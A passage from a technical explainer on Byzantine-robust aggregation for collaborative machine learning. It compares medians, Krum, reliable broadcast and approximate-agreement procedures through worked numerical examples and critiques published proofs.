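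The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes and can discard what honest clients have learned. If three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the median of every coordinate is zero and the model does not change. The mean and the geometric median are both $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Gradients can look like this when each client's data affect different parameters.

Bolatov and colleagues prove a bound for the coordinate-wise median that is $\sqrt d$ times as large as the one for the geometric median. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000, but most of it comes from the way the proof adds up the coordinates. In each coordinate, the median's error is at most $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$ times the mean honest deviation, and therefore at most the same factor times the root mean square deviation, which is at least as large. Squaring these bounds and adding them over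 all coordinates shows that the total error is at most the same factor times the root mean square distance of the honest vectors from their average. With nine honest vectors in a group of ten, that distance is at most three times the mean distance, so the bound for the coordinate-wise median is at most three times the one for the geometric median, whatever the number of parameters.

The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. In the four-vector example, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ tie for it. Cambus and colleagues show that the medoid lies within $(3n-2t)/(n-2t)$ radii of the centre of the honest ball, which is 3.5 for ten clients and $t=1$, and that no guarantee of 2 radii or less is possible. The medoid carries the full noise of one client's gradient. Averaging ten gradients cuts the length of the noise to about a third, and the geometric median does nearly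 as well. Krum has the same drawback as the medoid because it also outputs a single client's vector, and MultiKrum reduces the noise by averaging.

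## Why peers compute different aggregates, and how approximate agreement helps

When clients train without a server, a Byzantine client can make them aggregate different sets of vectors. It can send its vector to only some clients, or send different vectors to different clients.

The honest gradients in the four-client example are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,3)$. Two of the honest clients, A and B, each compute the geometric median of the gradients they receive.

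| Byzantine client sends to A | and to B | A's median | B's median | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | nothing | (1, 1) | (1.58, 1.58) | 0.82 |
| (3, 3) | nothing | (3, 3) | (1.58, 1.58) | 2.01 |
| (−2, −2) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 2.83 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, aggregates that are 2.83 apart move the two models only 0.028 apart in one iteration. But the Byzantine client can repeat this in every iteration, and if the gradients stayed the same, the models would be 28 apart after 1,000 iterations. Training does little to close this gap, because A and B follow aggregates of the same honest gradients and neither aggregate points towards the other client's model. The gradients also become less useful as the models separate, because a gradient computed on one client's model may be irrelevant to another's, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborative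 Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. This is especially likely if the loss has many separate valleys, as it does for neural networks.

### Reliable broadcast

Reliable broadcast prevents honest clients from accepting two different vectors from the same sender. In *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, Cambus and Melnyk (2023) trace the method to Gabriel Bracha. Abraham, Amit and Dolev (2005) describe a variant in *Optimal Resilience Asynchronous Approximate Agreement*. With $n=10$ clients and $t=3$, the sender first sends its vector to everyone. Each client forwards the first version it receives to all the others, and never forwards a second version from that sender in the same round. A client that has heard nothing from the sender forwards a version once $t+1=4$ clients have sent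 it. Every client accepts a version when it has copies from $n-t=7$ clients.

Suppose an honest client accepts version $m$. At most three of the seven copies it received came from Byzantine clients, so at least four honest clients forwarded $m$ and will not forward anything else. That leaves at most six clients to forward another version, and acceptance requires seven. If the sender is honest, all the honest clients, of whom there are at least seven, forward the same vector, and every honest client accepts it.

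A Byzantine client can still withhold its vector from some clients for a while. Suppose it sends the vector to four honest clients, and all three Byzantine clients pass copies to A only. A has seven copies and accepts the vector, while B has four. The three honest clients who had heard nothing from the sender also have four copies, so they forward the vector, and B accepts it one step later. If the sub-round has ended by then, B computes its aggregate without that vector. Cambus and Melnyk therefore rely only on the weaker guarantee that two honest clients who accept a vector from the same sender accept the same vector.

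In the table above, reliable broadcast rules out the last row but not the other two, so the largest distance falls from 2.83 to 2.01. This is a modest gain for a procedure that multiplies the traffic among ten clients by ten. The clients still need another procedure to bring their results closer together.

### Exact and approximate agreement

Honest clients could all agree on exactly the same set of vectors, then apply any deterministic rule, including the geometric median, and get identical results. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986), which introduced approximate agreement, mentions this option. But even in a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time, a deterministic algorithm needs at least $t+1$ rounds of communication in the worst case to reach exact agreement. In an asynchronous network, where messages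 can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee exact agreement if even one client may fail.

Approximate agreement asks for less. Every honest client $i$ must stop after finitely many rounds with an output $y_i$ such that any two honest outputs satisfy

$$\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. The outputs must also satisfy a validity condition, which ties them to the honest inputs. Without one, clients could simply all output zero. Dolev and colleagues worked with single numbers and required each output to lie between the smallest and the largest honest input.

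In each round of their synchronous algorithm, every client sends its current number to all the others, discards the $t$ smallest and $t$ largest numbers it receives, and averages a selection of the rest. Suppose three honest clients hold 0, 4 and 8, and a Byzantine client sends −100 to one of them and 100 to another. The client that receives −100 discards −100 and 8 and moves to 2, while the client that receives 100 discards 0 and 100 and moves to 6. If the third client receives nothing from the Byzantine client, it uses a default of 0 and also moves to 2. The spread of the honest clients' numbers has fallen from 8 to 4.

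Dolev and colleagues prove that each round divides the spread by at least $\lfloor (n-2t-1)/t \rfloor + 1$, which is at least 2 when $n > 3t$. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the initial spread to $\varepsilon$. The next table compares this algorithm with exact agreement for ten clients reducing their spread a thousandfold. The traffic listed for exact agreement is for the original Byzantine generals algorithm, run once for each client's vector.

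| t | Rounds, exact | Rounds, approximate | Vectors sent, exact | Vectors sent, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 810 | 360 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5,850 | 630 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 36,090 | 900 |

Exact agreement takes fewer rounds in all three cases. The usual argument that approximate agreement is faster applies to larger groups. With 100 clients and $t=33$, exact agreement needs at least 34 rounds, while approximate agreement still needs ten. In a group of ten, the advantage of approximate agreement is lower traffic, because clients send only their own current vector and don't relay anyone else's. Adding reliable broadcast to every round would multiply the last column by ten and remove that advantage for $t=1$ and $t=2$. Cambus and colleagues justify approximate agreement for collaborative learning by arguing that $t+1$ rounds are slow when there are many Byzantine clients, but they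 test it with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, and exact agreement looks competitive at that size.

### Why fewer than a third may be Byzantine

Both kinds of agreement require $t < n/3$ if clients cannot sign their messages. To see why, suppose there are three clients, where A holds 0, C holds 1, and B is Byzantine. B tells A that it holds 0 and tells C that it holds 1. When C reports to A that B claimed to hold 1, A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. If C were the liar, both honest inputs would be 0 and A would have to output 0. A therefore outputs 0, and C outputs 1 by the same reasoning, so their values never get closer.

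Digital signatures would let C show A the message that B signed. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of approximate agreement, Ghinea and Liu-Zhang explain that signatures raise the limit to $t < n/2$ in synchronous networks. In asynchronous networks the limit remains one third even with signatures, because a client cannot wait for more than $n-t$ vectors. The $t$ missing vectors may belong to honest but slow clients, while $t$ of those that arrived came from Byzantine clients.

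Dolev and colleagues reached the limit of one third for synchronous networks, but their asynchronous algorithm needed $n \geq 5t+1$. Abraham and colleagues reached the one-third limit for asynchronous networks nearly two decades later. Cambus and Melnyk also credit them with the synchronous result, but Dolev and colleagues already had it. Reliable broadcast alone was not enough to reach the limit in asynchronous networks. Suppose four clients hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, one of them is Byzantine, and everyone waits for three values. An attacker who controls the delays can make the clients holding 0 receive 0, 0, 1 and the clients holding 1 receive 0, 1, 1. After discarding the smallest and largest values, each client is left with its starting value, and this can repeat forever.

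To prevent this, Abraham and colleagues make each client report the first $n-t$ values it accepted. A client counts another as a witness once it has accepted every value in that client's report, and it moves on only when it has $n-t$ witnesses. Any two clients then share at least $t+1$ witnesses. At least one of these is honest, so both clients have accepted the $n-t$ values in its report. This overlap lets every round halve the spread. Synchronous networks do not need witnesses, because every honest vector arrives on time and any two honest clients therefore share at least the honest vectors.

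### Where the agreed vector may lie

For vectors, there are several ways to generalise the rule that outputs must lie between the honest inputs. Cambus and Melnyk compare four validity conditions:

- Weak validity: if there are no Byzantine clients and all inputs are equal, every client outputs that input.
- Strong validity: if all honest inputs are equal, every honest client outputs that input, whatever the Byzantine clients do.
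- Box validity: every honest output lies in the trusted box, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all honest inputs.
- Convex validity: every honest output lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs.

If three honest clients hold the vectors $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and a fourth client is Byzantine, convex validity confines the outputs to the triangle between the three points. Box validity allows the square with opposite corners $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, including the point $(3,3)$ outside the triangle. Strong validity allows even $(1000,1000)$, because the honest vectors are not all equal. If all three honest vectors were $(0,0)$, strong, box and convex validity would all require the output $(0,0)$, while weak validity would still allow any output because a Byzantine client is present.

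Strong validity by itself offers almost no protection in training, because noisy gradients are practically never equal. Box validity limits the damage, but it can lose a property that all honest clients' gradients share. Suppose two honest gradients are $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. A step against either one, or against any point in their convex hull, lowers the sum of the two parameters. Their trusted box also contains $(-1,-1)$, and a step against that vector raises both parameters, whereas a step against the average gradient $(1,1)$ lowers both.

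Vaidya and Garg (2013) give another example in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. Three honest clients hold the probability vectors $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, $(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16)$ and $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23)$. If they agree on each coordinate separately, they may end up with $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, which is not a probability vector because its entries sum to one half. This matters less for gradients, which have no such constraint.

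### The safe area

Mendes, Herlihy, Vaidya and Garg achieve convex validity with a region called the safe area. A client takes every subset of $n-t$ of the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, forms the convex hull of each subset, and keeps only the points that lie in all of these hulls:

$$\bigcap_{|I| = n-t} \mathrm{Conv}(\{v_i : i \in I\})$$

At least one subset contains only honest vectors, so the safe area lies within the honest hull even though nobody knows which subset that is. On a line, the safe area is the interval spanned by the values that remain after discarding the $t$ smallest and $t$ largest. For four points at the corners of a square and $t=1$, the subsets form four triangles that share only the centre of the square.

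The safe area can be empty. With three points in the plane and $t=1$, the hulls are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point. Vaidya and Garg extend this example to $d$ dimensions with $d+1$ vectors: the origin and the $d$ vectors that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the vector with a 1 in coordinate $k$ gives a hull in which coordinate $k$ is always zero, so only the origin can lie in all of these hulls. But the hull that leaves out the origin does not contain it. For general $t$, clients need

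$$n \geq (d+1)t + 1$$

Tverberg's theorem guarantees that this many clients are enough. It states that any $(d+1)t+1$ points can be divided into $t+1$ groups whose convex hulls share a point. A subset of $n-t$ vectors omits only $t$ vectors, so it contains at least one whole group. The shared point therefore lies in the hull of every such subset, and hence in the safe area.

For a model with a million parameters and one Byzantine client, the condition requires 1,000,002 clients. Ten clients, one of them Byzantine, could train a model with at most eight parameters. Better communication doesn't remove this requirement. In *Network-Agnostic Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience*, Ghinea, Melnyk and Milentijević (2026) found the exact number of clients required when they don't know whether their network is synchronous, and it still grows in proportion to the dimension.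 Peers who train neural networks therefore have to give up convex validity. This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because points in the safe area can be poor estimates of the honest clients' mean or median.

### Averaging agreement and its link to learning

El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace convex validity with a requirement that the outputs stay near the honest mean. Let $x$ stand for the honest inputs and $y$ for the honest outputs, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two honest vectors. A deterministic procedure solves $C$-averaging agreement if, for every number $N$ that the clients choose,

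$$\Delta(y) \leq \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \bar y - \bar x \rVert \leq C\,\Delta(x)$$

The constant $C$ must not depend on $N$, so the bound on drift from the honest mean stays the same however many times clients halve their spread. For randomised procedures, the same bounds apply to the expected squares. If all honest inputs are equal, $\Delta(x)$ is zero and the outputs must equal the inputs, so averaging agreement implies strong validity. Convex validity would give $C \leq 1$, because no point in the honest hull is further than $\Delta(x)$ from the honest mean.

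El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement and collaborative learning are equivalent. Learning succeeds, by their definition, if the honest clients' models end up within a small distance $\delta$ of each other and the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, taken at their average model, has length at most $(1+\delta)\,C K$ (again in expected squares). Here $K$ is the largest distance between two honest clients' true gradients at the same parameters, so it measures how much their data differ. Any $C$-averaging agreement procedure yields a learning algorithm with the same $C$.

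Conversely, clients can use a learning algorithm to agree on a vector near the mean of their inputs $x_j$. Each client takes $\lVert \theta - x_j \rVert^2$ as its loss, which has gradient $2(\theta - x_j)$. Two clients' gradients then differ by at most $2\Delta(x)$, so $K = 2\Delta(x)$. The gradient of the average loss is $2(\theta - \bar x)$. If its length is at most $(1+\delta)\,C K$, then $\theta$ is within $(1+\delta)\,C\,\Delta(x)$ of the honest mean.

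Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on learning. For example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that no synchronous procedure can achieve a $C$ below $f/(n-f)$, which is one ninth for one Byzantine client in ten. In that case, no learning algorithm for peers can guarantee a final gradient much shorter than $K/9$. A procedure with a smaller $C$ does not necessarily train a better model on a particular dataset, since the equivalence covers all possible losses and attacks at once. The equivalence also compares a procedure's output with the honest clients' mean, so a procedure gains nothing by reaching their geometric median instead.

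### Agreement on both gradients and parameters

The learning algorithm in this proof uses agreement twice in every training iteration. All clients start from the same parameters, which they generate from a shared random seed. In iteration $\tau$, each client goes through these steps:

1. It computes a stochastic gradient on its own model.
2. It takes part in averaging agreement on the gradients, with $N = \lceil \log_2 \tau \rceil$, which divides their spread by at least $\tau$.
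3. It updates its model with the gradient it has obtained.
4. It takes part in averaging agreement on the parameters, with $N=1$, which halves the distance between the models.

If peers agreed only on gradients, their models could still drift slowly apart. Without any agreement procedure, disagreement about the gradients could separate two models by up to some distance $a$ in each iteration, or $1000a$ over 1,000 iterations. Step 2 reduces the drift in iteration $\tau$ to $a/\tau$, which adds up to about $7.5a$ over the same period, but the sum keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of iterations. With step 4, the distance between the models settles near $a/\tau$, or about a thousandth of $a$ after 1,000 iterations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a matching result for the expected squared distance, which falls at least as fast as $1/\tau^2$.

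Cambus and colleagues adopt the logarithmic schedule but describe agreement on gradients only, so the proof that the models stay close to each other does not apply to their set-up. They also run $\log \tau$ sub-rounds. In the original algorithm, $\log_2 \tau$ is the number of times the spread must halve, and the number of sub-rounds is this multiplied by a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. For ten clients, one of them Byzantine, in an asynchronous network, the minimum-diameter rule described below needs 14 sub-rounds on the gradients in iteration 1,000, plus two on the parameters.

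Two special cases need fewer steps. If the data are i.i.d., clients can skip the agreement on gradients and still have a guarantee, because honest gradients at the same parameters differ only by noise. With a trusted server, there is only one model, so step 4 is unnecessary. In the general case, the number of iterations required for the guarantee grows as $1/\delta^3$, so halving $\delta$ takes eight times as many. Batches must also grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks near the end and noise then lets Byzantine clients do more harm.

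### The minimum-diameter rule and the trimmed mean

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose two procedures for averaging agreement. In both, each client repeats a simple rule over several sub-rounds, using its output from one sub-round as its input to the next.

The first is minimum-diameter averaging (MDA, here MD-MEAN). Among all subsets that leave out $t$ of the received vectors, a client picks the one with the smallest diameter (the distance between its two most distant vectors) and takes its mean. In a synchronous network, Cambus and colleagues fix the subset size at $n-t$. In the four-client example with the flipped vector $(-2,-2)$, the three honest vectors have a diameter of 3.16, and every other subset of three has a diameter of at least 4.47. The rule therefore excludes the attacker's vector and returns the honest mean, $(1.67, 1.67)$. If the attacker copies $(3,3)$ instead, several subsets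 tie at 3.16. Their means include $(2.67, 2)$ and $(2, 2.67)$, so a tiny difference in what two clients receive can lead to quite different results. Four clients are too few for the rule's guarantee, which requires $n \geq 6t+1$ in asynchronous networks and $n \geq 4t+1$ in synchronous ones.

If $t$ is a fixed share of the clients, the time needed to find the best subset grows exponentially with the number of clients. The number of subsets to compare rises from 45 with 10 clients and $t=2$ to about 17 trillion with 100 clients and $t=10$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a faster variant in which each client discards the $t$ vectors furthest from its own and averages the rest. This variant requires $n \geq 7t+1$.

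Their other procedure uses the trimmed mean. For each coordinate, a client discards the $t$ smallest and $t$ largest values and averages the rest. In the four-client example with the flip, this leaves 0 and 2 in each coordinate, so the result is $(1,1)$. The outputs always lie in the trusted box. El-Mhamdi and colleagues combine the rule with reliable broadcast and witnesses, so that it needs only $n \geq 3t+1$ clients in asynchronous networks, the fewest possible. They also state that $n \geq 2t+1$ is enough in synchronous networks, but the three-client example shows that this cannot be true without signatures or an equivalent.

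The trimmed mean tolerates more Byzantine clients but has a weaker guarantee. The table lists the proven values of $C$ for asynchronous networks with one Byzantine client, and the value that no procedure can beat.

| | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any procedure | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| MD-MEAN | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.33 | 0.40 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured how much agreement slows training. They compared ten clients running their procedures with ten clients who exchange vectors once and average them. For image-recognition models with up to about 23 million parameters, MD-MEAN was 1.5 to 1.7 times slower in the version for i.i.d. data and 3.9 to 4.8 times slower in the full version, which includes agreement on gradients. The trimmed mean was 22 to 24 times slower in the i.i.d. version and 46 to 51 times slower in the full version, mostly because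 of the extra messages for reliable broadcast and witnesses. For two much smaller models, the full version was about 40 times slower with MD-MEAN and more than 300 times slower with the trimmed mean. Plain averaging leaves most of the network's bandwidth unused for such small models, so the additional rounds of communication cause a larger relative slowdown.

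## Why known agreement rules miss the geometric median

The agreement procedures described so far aim at the honest clients' mean, or at a region around it. Peers who want the protection of the geometric median need outputs close to the geometric median of the honest vectors (the "honest median"). Cambus and colleagues examined whether three existing approaches achieve this: agreement in the safe area, Krum, and the minimum-diameter rule with a median in place of the mean. All three fail in some way, although the result for Krum is due more to how Cambus and colleagues measure errors than to Krum itself.

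### Error relative to what is achievable

A Byzantine client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, so no rule can always find the honest median. If $t$ clients are Byzantine, the honest vectors form one of the subsets of $n-t$ vectors, but nobody can tell which. Cambus and colleagues therefore treat the median of every such subset as a candidate:

$$S_{\text{geo}} = \big\{\, \mathrm{Geo}(\{v_i : i \in I\}) \;:\; |I| = n-t \,\big\}$$

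They then take the smallest ball that contains all the candidates. If $r_{\text{cov}}$ is its radius and $\mu^*$ the honest median, the approximation ratio of an output $y$ is

$$\frac{\lVert y - \mu^* \rVert}{r_{\text{cov}}}$$

The centre of the ball is within $r_{\text{cov}}$ of every candidate, so a rule that outputs the centre has a ratio of at most 1. No rule can guarantee a smaller ratio, because every point is at least $r_{\text{cov}}$ away from some candidate, and that candidate may be the honest median.

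In the four-client example with the flipped vector $(-2,-2)$ and $t=1$, the four subsets of three vectors have medians $(1.58, 1.58)$, $(0.42, 0.42)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The smallest ball around these medians has centre $(1,1)$ and radius 1.41. The geometric median of all four vectors happens to be this centre. It is 0.82 from the honest median, and dividing that distance by the radius gives a ratio of 0.58. The plain mean has a ratio of 0.83. If the Byzantine client sends $(-200,-200)$ instead, the subset medians do not change, but the mean's ratio rises to 50.

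Cambus and Melnyk introduced this kind of ratio for the mean. Averaging agreement limits the error to a multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors, so a single honest client with unusual data can make the limit so loose that even an inaccurate rule satisfies it. The ratio adapts to the vectors. When they are similar, the candidates lie close together and a rule has to be accurate. When one vector lies far from the rest, the ball around the candidates is large and the ratio allows a larger error. In their work on centroids, Cambus and colleagues illustrate this with six clients, one of which moves towards the others. The ball around the candidate means shrinks steadily but never vanishes, because any of the other five clients could also be Byzantine.

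For the mean, however, this tolerance is too loose. The average of all $n$ vectors is also the average of all the candidate means, so it always lies in their ball and its ratio never exceeds 2. With $(-200,-200)$ in the four-client example, the plain mean is 71 away from the honest mean, but the ball's radius is 48, so the ratio is only 1.5. An undefended average can therefore have a low ratio while the model goes badly wrong, so Cambus and colleagues also ask for a validity condition. The ratio is more informative for the median because Byzantine clients cannot move the candidates far. With ten clients and $t=1$, each candidate comes from nine vectors, at most one of them Byzantine, so it lies within 1.01 radii of the centre of the honest ball, by the argument about the angle of the pulls.

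### If fewer than t clients are Byzantine

The ratio makes sense only if the honest median lies among the candidates or close to them. When exactly $t$ clients are Byzantine, the honest median is one of the candidates. When fewer are Byzantine, it is the median of more than $n-t$ vectors and need not be a candidate. It can even lie outside the candidates' convex hull, although Cambus and colleagues state that it cannot.

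Cambus and Melnyk prove the corresponding statement for means by taking all subsets of $n-t$ honest vectors. Every honest vector belongs to equally many of these subsets, so the average of the subset means is the honest mean. This averaging argument does not work for geometric medians, so Cambus and colleagues use a different one. They assume that if a plane passes through a geometric median, each side, including the plane itself, contains at least half of the vectors.

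This holds for numbers on a line but fails in two dimensions. The geometric median of the three corners of an equilateral triangle is its centre, and a line through the centre parallel to one edge has two corners on one side and only one on the other. A different kind of median would not fix the argument. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-Robot Systems Using Centerpoint* (Li, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) uses a point designed to have many vectors on each side of every plane through it. In $d$ dimensions, such a point can guarantee only a share of $1/(d+1)$ on each side, or a third in two dimensions.

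A small counterexample shows that the statement is wrong, as well as the proof. Suppose $n=4$, $t=1$ and all four clients are honest, with the vectors $(-3,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The diagonals of this trapezium cross at $(0, 0.75)$. The unit vectors from that point to the four corners sum to zero, so it is the honest median. If we leave out any one vector, the other three form a triangle with an angle of more than 120 degrees at $(-1,1)$ or $(1,1)$. The unit vectors from that corner to the other two then sum to a vector shorter than 1, so the corner is the triangle's geometric median. The only candidates are therefore $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Their convex hull is the segment between them, which passes 0.25 above the honest median.

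The ratio still holds in this example, because the honest median is inside the ball around the candidates, which has centre $(0,1)$ and radius 1. But the smallest box around the candidates is the same segment, so it does not contain the honest median either. The guarantee for the hyperbox algorithm that Cambus and colleagues propose assumes that the honest median lies in that box, an assumption that fails here. Their negative results about other rules do not depend on the false statement, because they all use examples with exactly $t$ Byzantine clients.

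### The safe area can ignore a large majority

With four parameters and one Byzantine client, six clients are the minimum that guarantees a safe area exists. Suppose the Byzantine client and one honest client send the zero vector, and the other four honest clients each send $(1,0,0,0)$ with 0.001 added to a different coordinate. The honest median is then very close to $(1,0,0,0)$, because four of the five honest vectors are near that point.

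The safe area nevertheless contains only the zero vector. The four clustered vectors are linearly independent, so they combine to give any point in at most one way. A point in the safe area must lie in the hull whichever of the four is left out, so its combination cannot use any of them, and the point must be zero.

Any five of the six vectors include at least three from the cluster, so every candidate median is within about a thousandth of the cluster, while the safe area is one unit away. The ratio exceeds 800 and grows without limit as the clustered vectors move closer together. Cambus and colleagues prove this for any $t$ in four or more dimensions, and for $t \geq 2$ in three. With three parameters and $t=1$, some subsets contain two zero vectors and two clustered ones. Cambus and colleagues place the median of such a subset halfway between the two pairs and get a ratio of 4. But the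 two clustered vectors lie in slightly different directions from zero, so their combined pull is slightly less than two units and the median stays at zero. This makes the ball larger and lowers the ratio to about 2.

The safe area has a smaller ratio on the same six vectors if the goal is the mean. The honest mean is about 0.8 in the first coordinate, and the candidate means range from 0.6 to 0.8, so the ball has a radius of 0.1 and the ratio is 8. Cambus and Melnyk use this construction to show that no rule that stays in the safe area can guarantee a ratio below $2d$. Leaving out one clustered vector always shifts the mean, but it doesn't shift the median as long as the cluster keeps its majority, so the ball shrinks to almost nothing only for the median.

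Leaving the honest hull can also make an aggregation rule fail, as a simulation by Li and colleagues shows. Twenty robots estimated the position of a target at $(4,4)$ while six Byzantine robots kept sending $(0,0)$. Robots that combined their estimates by the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median never reached the target. Robots that used the centerpoint, which stays in the honest hull if fewer than $n/(d+1)$ neighbours are Byzantine, reached it. Because the robots aggregated their estimates directly, whenever the median left the honest hull, the next step started from the displaced estimate. In two dimensions, twenty robots can use the centerpoint to protect against six attackers, but for neural networks it is as impractical as the safe area.

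### Krum and a ball of radius zero

For each vector $v_i$, Krum sums the distances to the $n-t-1$ closest other vectors, then outputs the vector with the smallest sum. Cambus and colleagues use this version. The original, by Blanchard and colleagues, squares the distances and counts one neighbour fewer. Multi-Krum averages the $q$ vectors with the smallest sums.

In the four-client example with the flip, Krum adds up two distances for each vector. The sums are 5.99 for $(2,0)$ and for $(0,2)$, 6.32 for $(3,3)$ and 8.94 for the Byzantine vector. Suppose Krum breaks the tie in favour of $(2,0)$. Its output is then 1.63 away from the honest median, which gives a ratio of 1.15. Now suppose the Byzantine client sends nothing. The sums of the honest vectors do not change, so Krum again outputs $(2,0)$ with the same error. But only three vectors arrive, so there is only one candidate median, the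 ball shrinks to a point and the ratio is infinite.

Cambus and colleagues prove that Krum's ratio is unbounded using this kind of case, where all Byzantine clients stay silent and the vector that Krum selects differs from the median. The proof does not show that Krum's output is far from the median. In this case the output is always within $3A$ of the median, where $A$ is the honest vectors' average distance from it. At least one honest vector is within $A$ of the median, so its average distance from all the honest vectors is at most $2A$. Krum selects a vector whose average distance is no larger, and by the triangle inequality that vector lies within $3A$ of the median.

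When the radius is zero, any error makes the ratio infinite. Even Weiszfeld's method has an infinite ratio if it stops a millionth away from the exact median. Cambus and colleagues extend their result to Multi-Krum, arguing that it gives the same output as Krum when only $n-t$ vectors arrive. This is wrong, because Multi-Krum still averages $q$ different vectors. In the example with the silent client and $q=3$, Multi-Krum returns the honest mean, $(1.67, 1.67)$. Its distance from the honest median is 0.13, about a thirteenth of Krum's error, but the ratio is still infinite.

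Cambus and Melnyk use a silent attacker in the same way to show that the standard safe-area algorithm has an unbounded ratio for the mean. Suppose one of ten clients is silent, two honest clients hold 0, and seven hold 1. The algorithm takes the centre of the safe area, 0.5, regardless of how many clients hold each value, which is well below the honest mean of 0.78.

### The median of the closest vectors

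Like MD-MEAN, MD-GEOM selects the $n-t$ closest vectors, but it outputs their geometric median instead of their mean. This output is always one of the candidates. If exactly $t$ clients are Byzantine, the honest median is also a candidate, so both medians lie in the same ball and the ratio is at most 2. A server that applies the rule once therefore has a guarantee that neither Krum nor the safe area provides.

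Peers have to repeat the rule over several sub-rounds, and Cambus and colleagues show that their vectors may never come closer. In an example with ten clients and $t=2$, four honest clients hold the vector $v_1$ and four hold a different vector $v_2$. One Byzantine client sends $v_1$ only to the honest clients that hold $v_1$, and the other sends $v_2$ only to those that hold $v_2$. Each honest client receives nine vectors and has to keep eight.

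| Honest clients holding | Receive | Keep | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | five $v_1$, four $v_2$ | five $v_1$, three $v_2$ | $v_1$ |
| $v_2$ | four $v_1$, five $v_2$ | three $v_1$, five $v_2$ | $v_2$ |

The next sub-round starts from the same state, so the Byzantine clients can repeat the attack forever. Reliable broadcast does not prevent this attack, since neither Byzantine client sends two different vectors.

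The example depends on how clients break ties. Any eight of the nine vectors include both $v_1$ and $v_2$, so all nine choices have the same diameter. If a client holding $v_1$ discards one of the four copies of $v_2$, it keeps the $v_1$ majority shown in the table. If it discards a copy of $v_1$ instead, four copies of each vector remain, and every point between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is a median. A natural way to break the tie is to discard the vector furthest from one's own, which leads to the endless loop.

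If the selection step is removed, the attack works even without ties. Each client then takes the geometric median of all nine vectors, five of which are copies of its own, so its vector doesn't change. Because the geometric median equals any vector held by a majority, withholding a single vector can move it between two distant points. The mean changes more gradually. With the choices in the table, the means of the two groups lie three eighths and five eighths of the way from $v_1$ to $v_2$, so one sub-round reduces the distance between the groups to a quarter of what it was. Cambus and Melnyk prove that if $t < n/4$, each sub-round of MD-MEAN multiplies the honest vectors' spread by at most $2t/(n-t)$, which is one half here.

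MD-GEOM fails here only at agreement. The honest clients are split four to four, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both exact geometric medians of the honest clients' vectors. But if the two groups update their models with these different vectors, the models move apart, no matter how many sub-rounds the clients run.

In *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues describe the same failure for the coordinate-wise median, which they say occurs "unless signatures are used". Signatures alone would not help against this attack, because neither Byzantine client sends conflicting vectors. The honest clients would also have to forward the vectors they receive, so that a vector sent to one half of them reaches the other half.

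To keep the loop going, the Byzantine clients have to know who holds which vector and choose their recipients accordingly, so a sign-flipping client that sends its vector to everyone does not cause this problem.

### What each validity condition costs

Cambus and colleagues worked out the best ratio a rule can guarantee for the mean under each validity condition. Their results apply to a server, or to peers who first agree exactly on the set of vectors.

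| Validity condition | No rule can guarantee less than | Some rule guarantees | Ten clients, $t=1$, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Box | $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \min\{\lfloor (n-t)/t \rfloor,\, d\}}$ | $2\sqrt{\min\{n,d\}}$ | between 2.1 and 6.3 |
| Convex | $2d$ | $2d$ | impossible |

The centre of the ball achieves a ratio of 1 under weak validity, but Byzantine clients can move it anywhere. Strong validity prevents this when the honest clients agree exactly, but no rule that satisfies it can guarantee a ratio below 2. Suppose nine of ten clients send 0 and one sends 1. The client that sent 1 might be Byzantine, in which case all honest inputs are 0 and the output must be 0. But if one of the other nine is Byzantine, the honest mean is $1/9$. The candidate means are 0 and $1/9$, so the ball's radius is $1/18$ and an output of 0 has a ratio of 2. MD-MEAN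 achieves this bound because its output is always one of the candidate means.

When peers repeat MD-MEAN for approximate agreement, their vectors can drift further in each sub-round. Cambus and Melnyk state a ratio of 3.8 for this case, but their proof undercounts the drift. Adding up the same steps correctly gives $2 + 2n/(n-3t)$, which is 4.9 for ten clients with $t=1$ and 7 with $t=2$. These are upper limits, so the actual drift may be much smaller.

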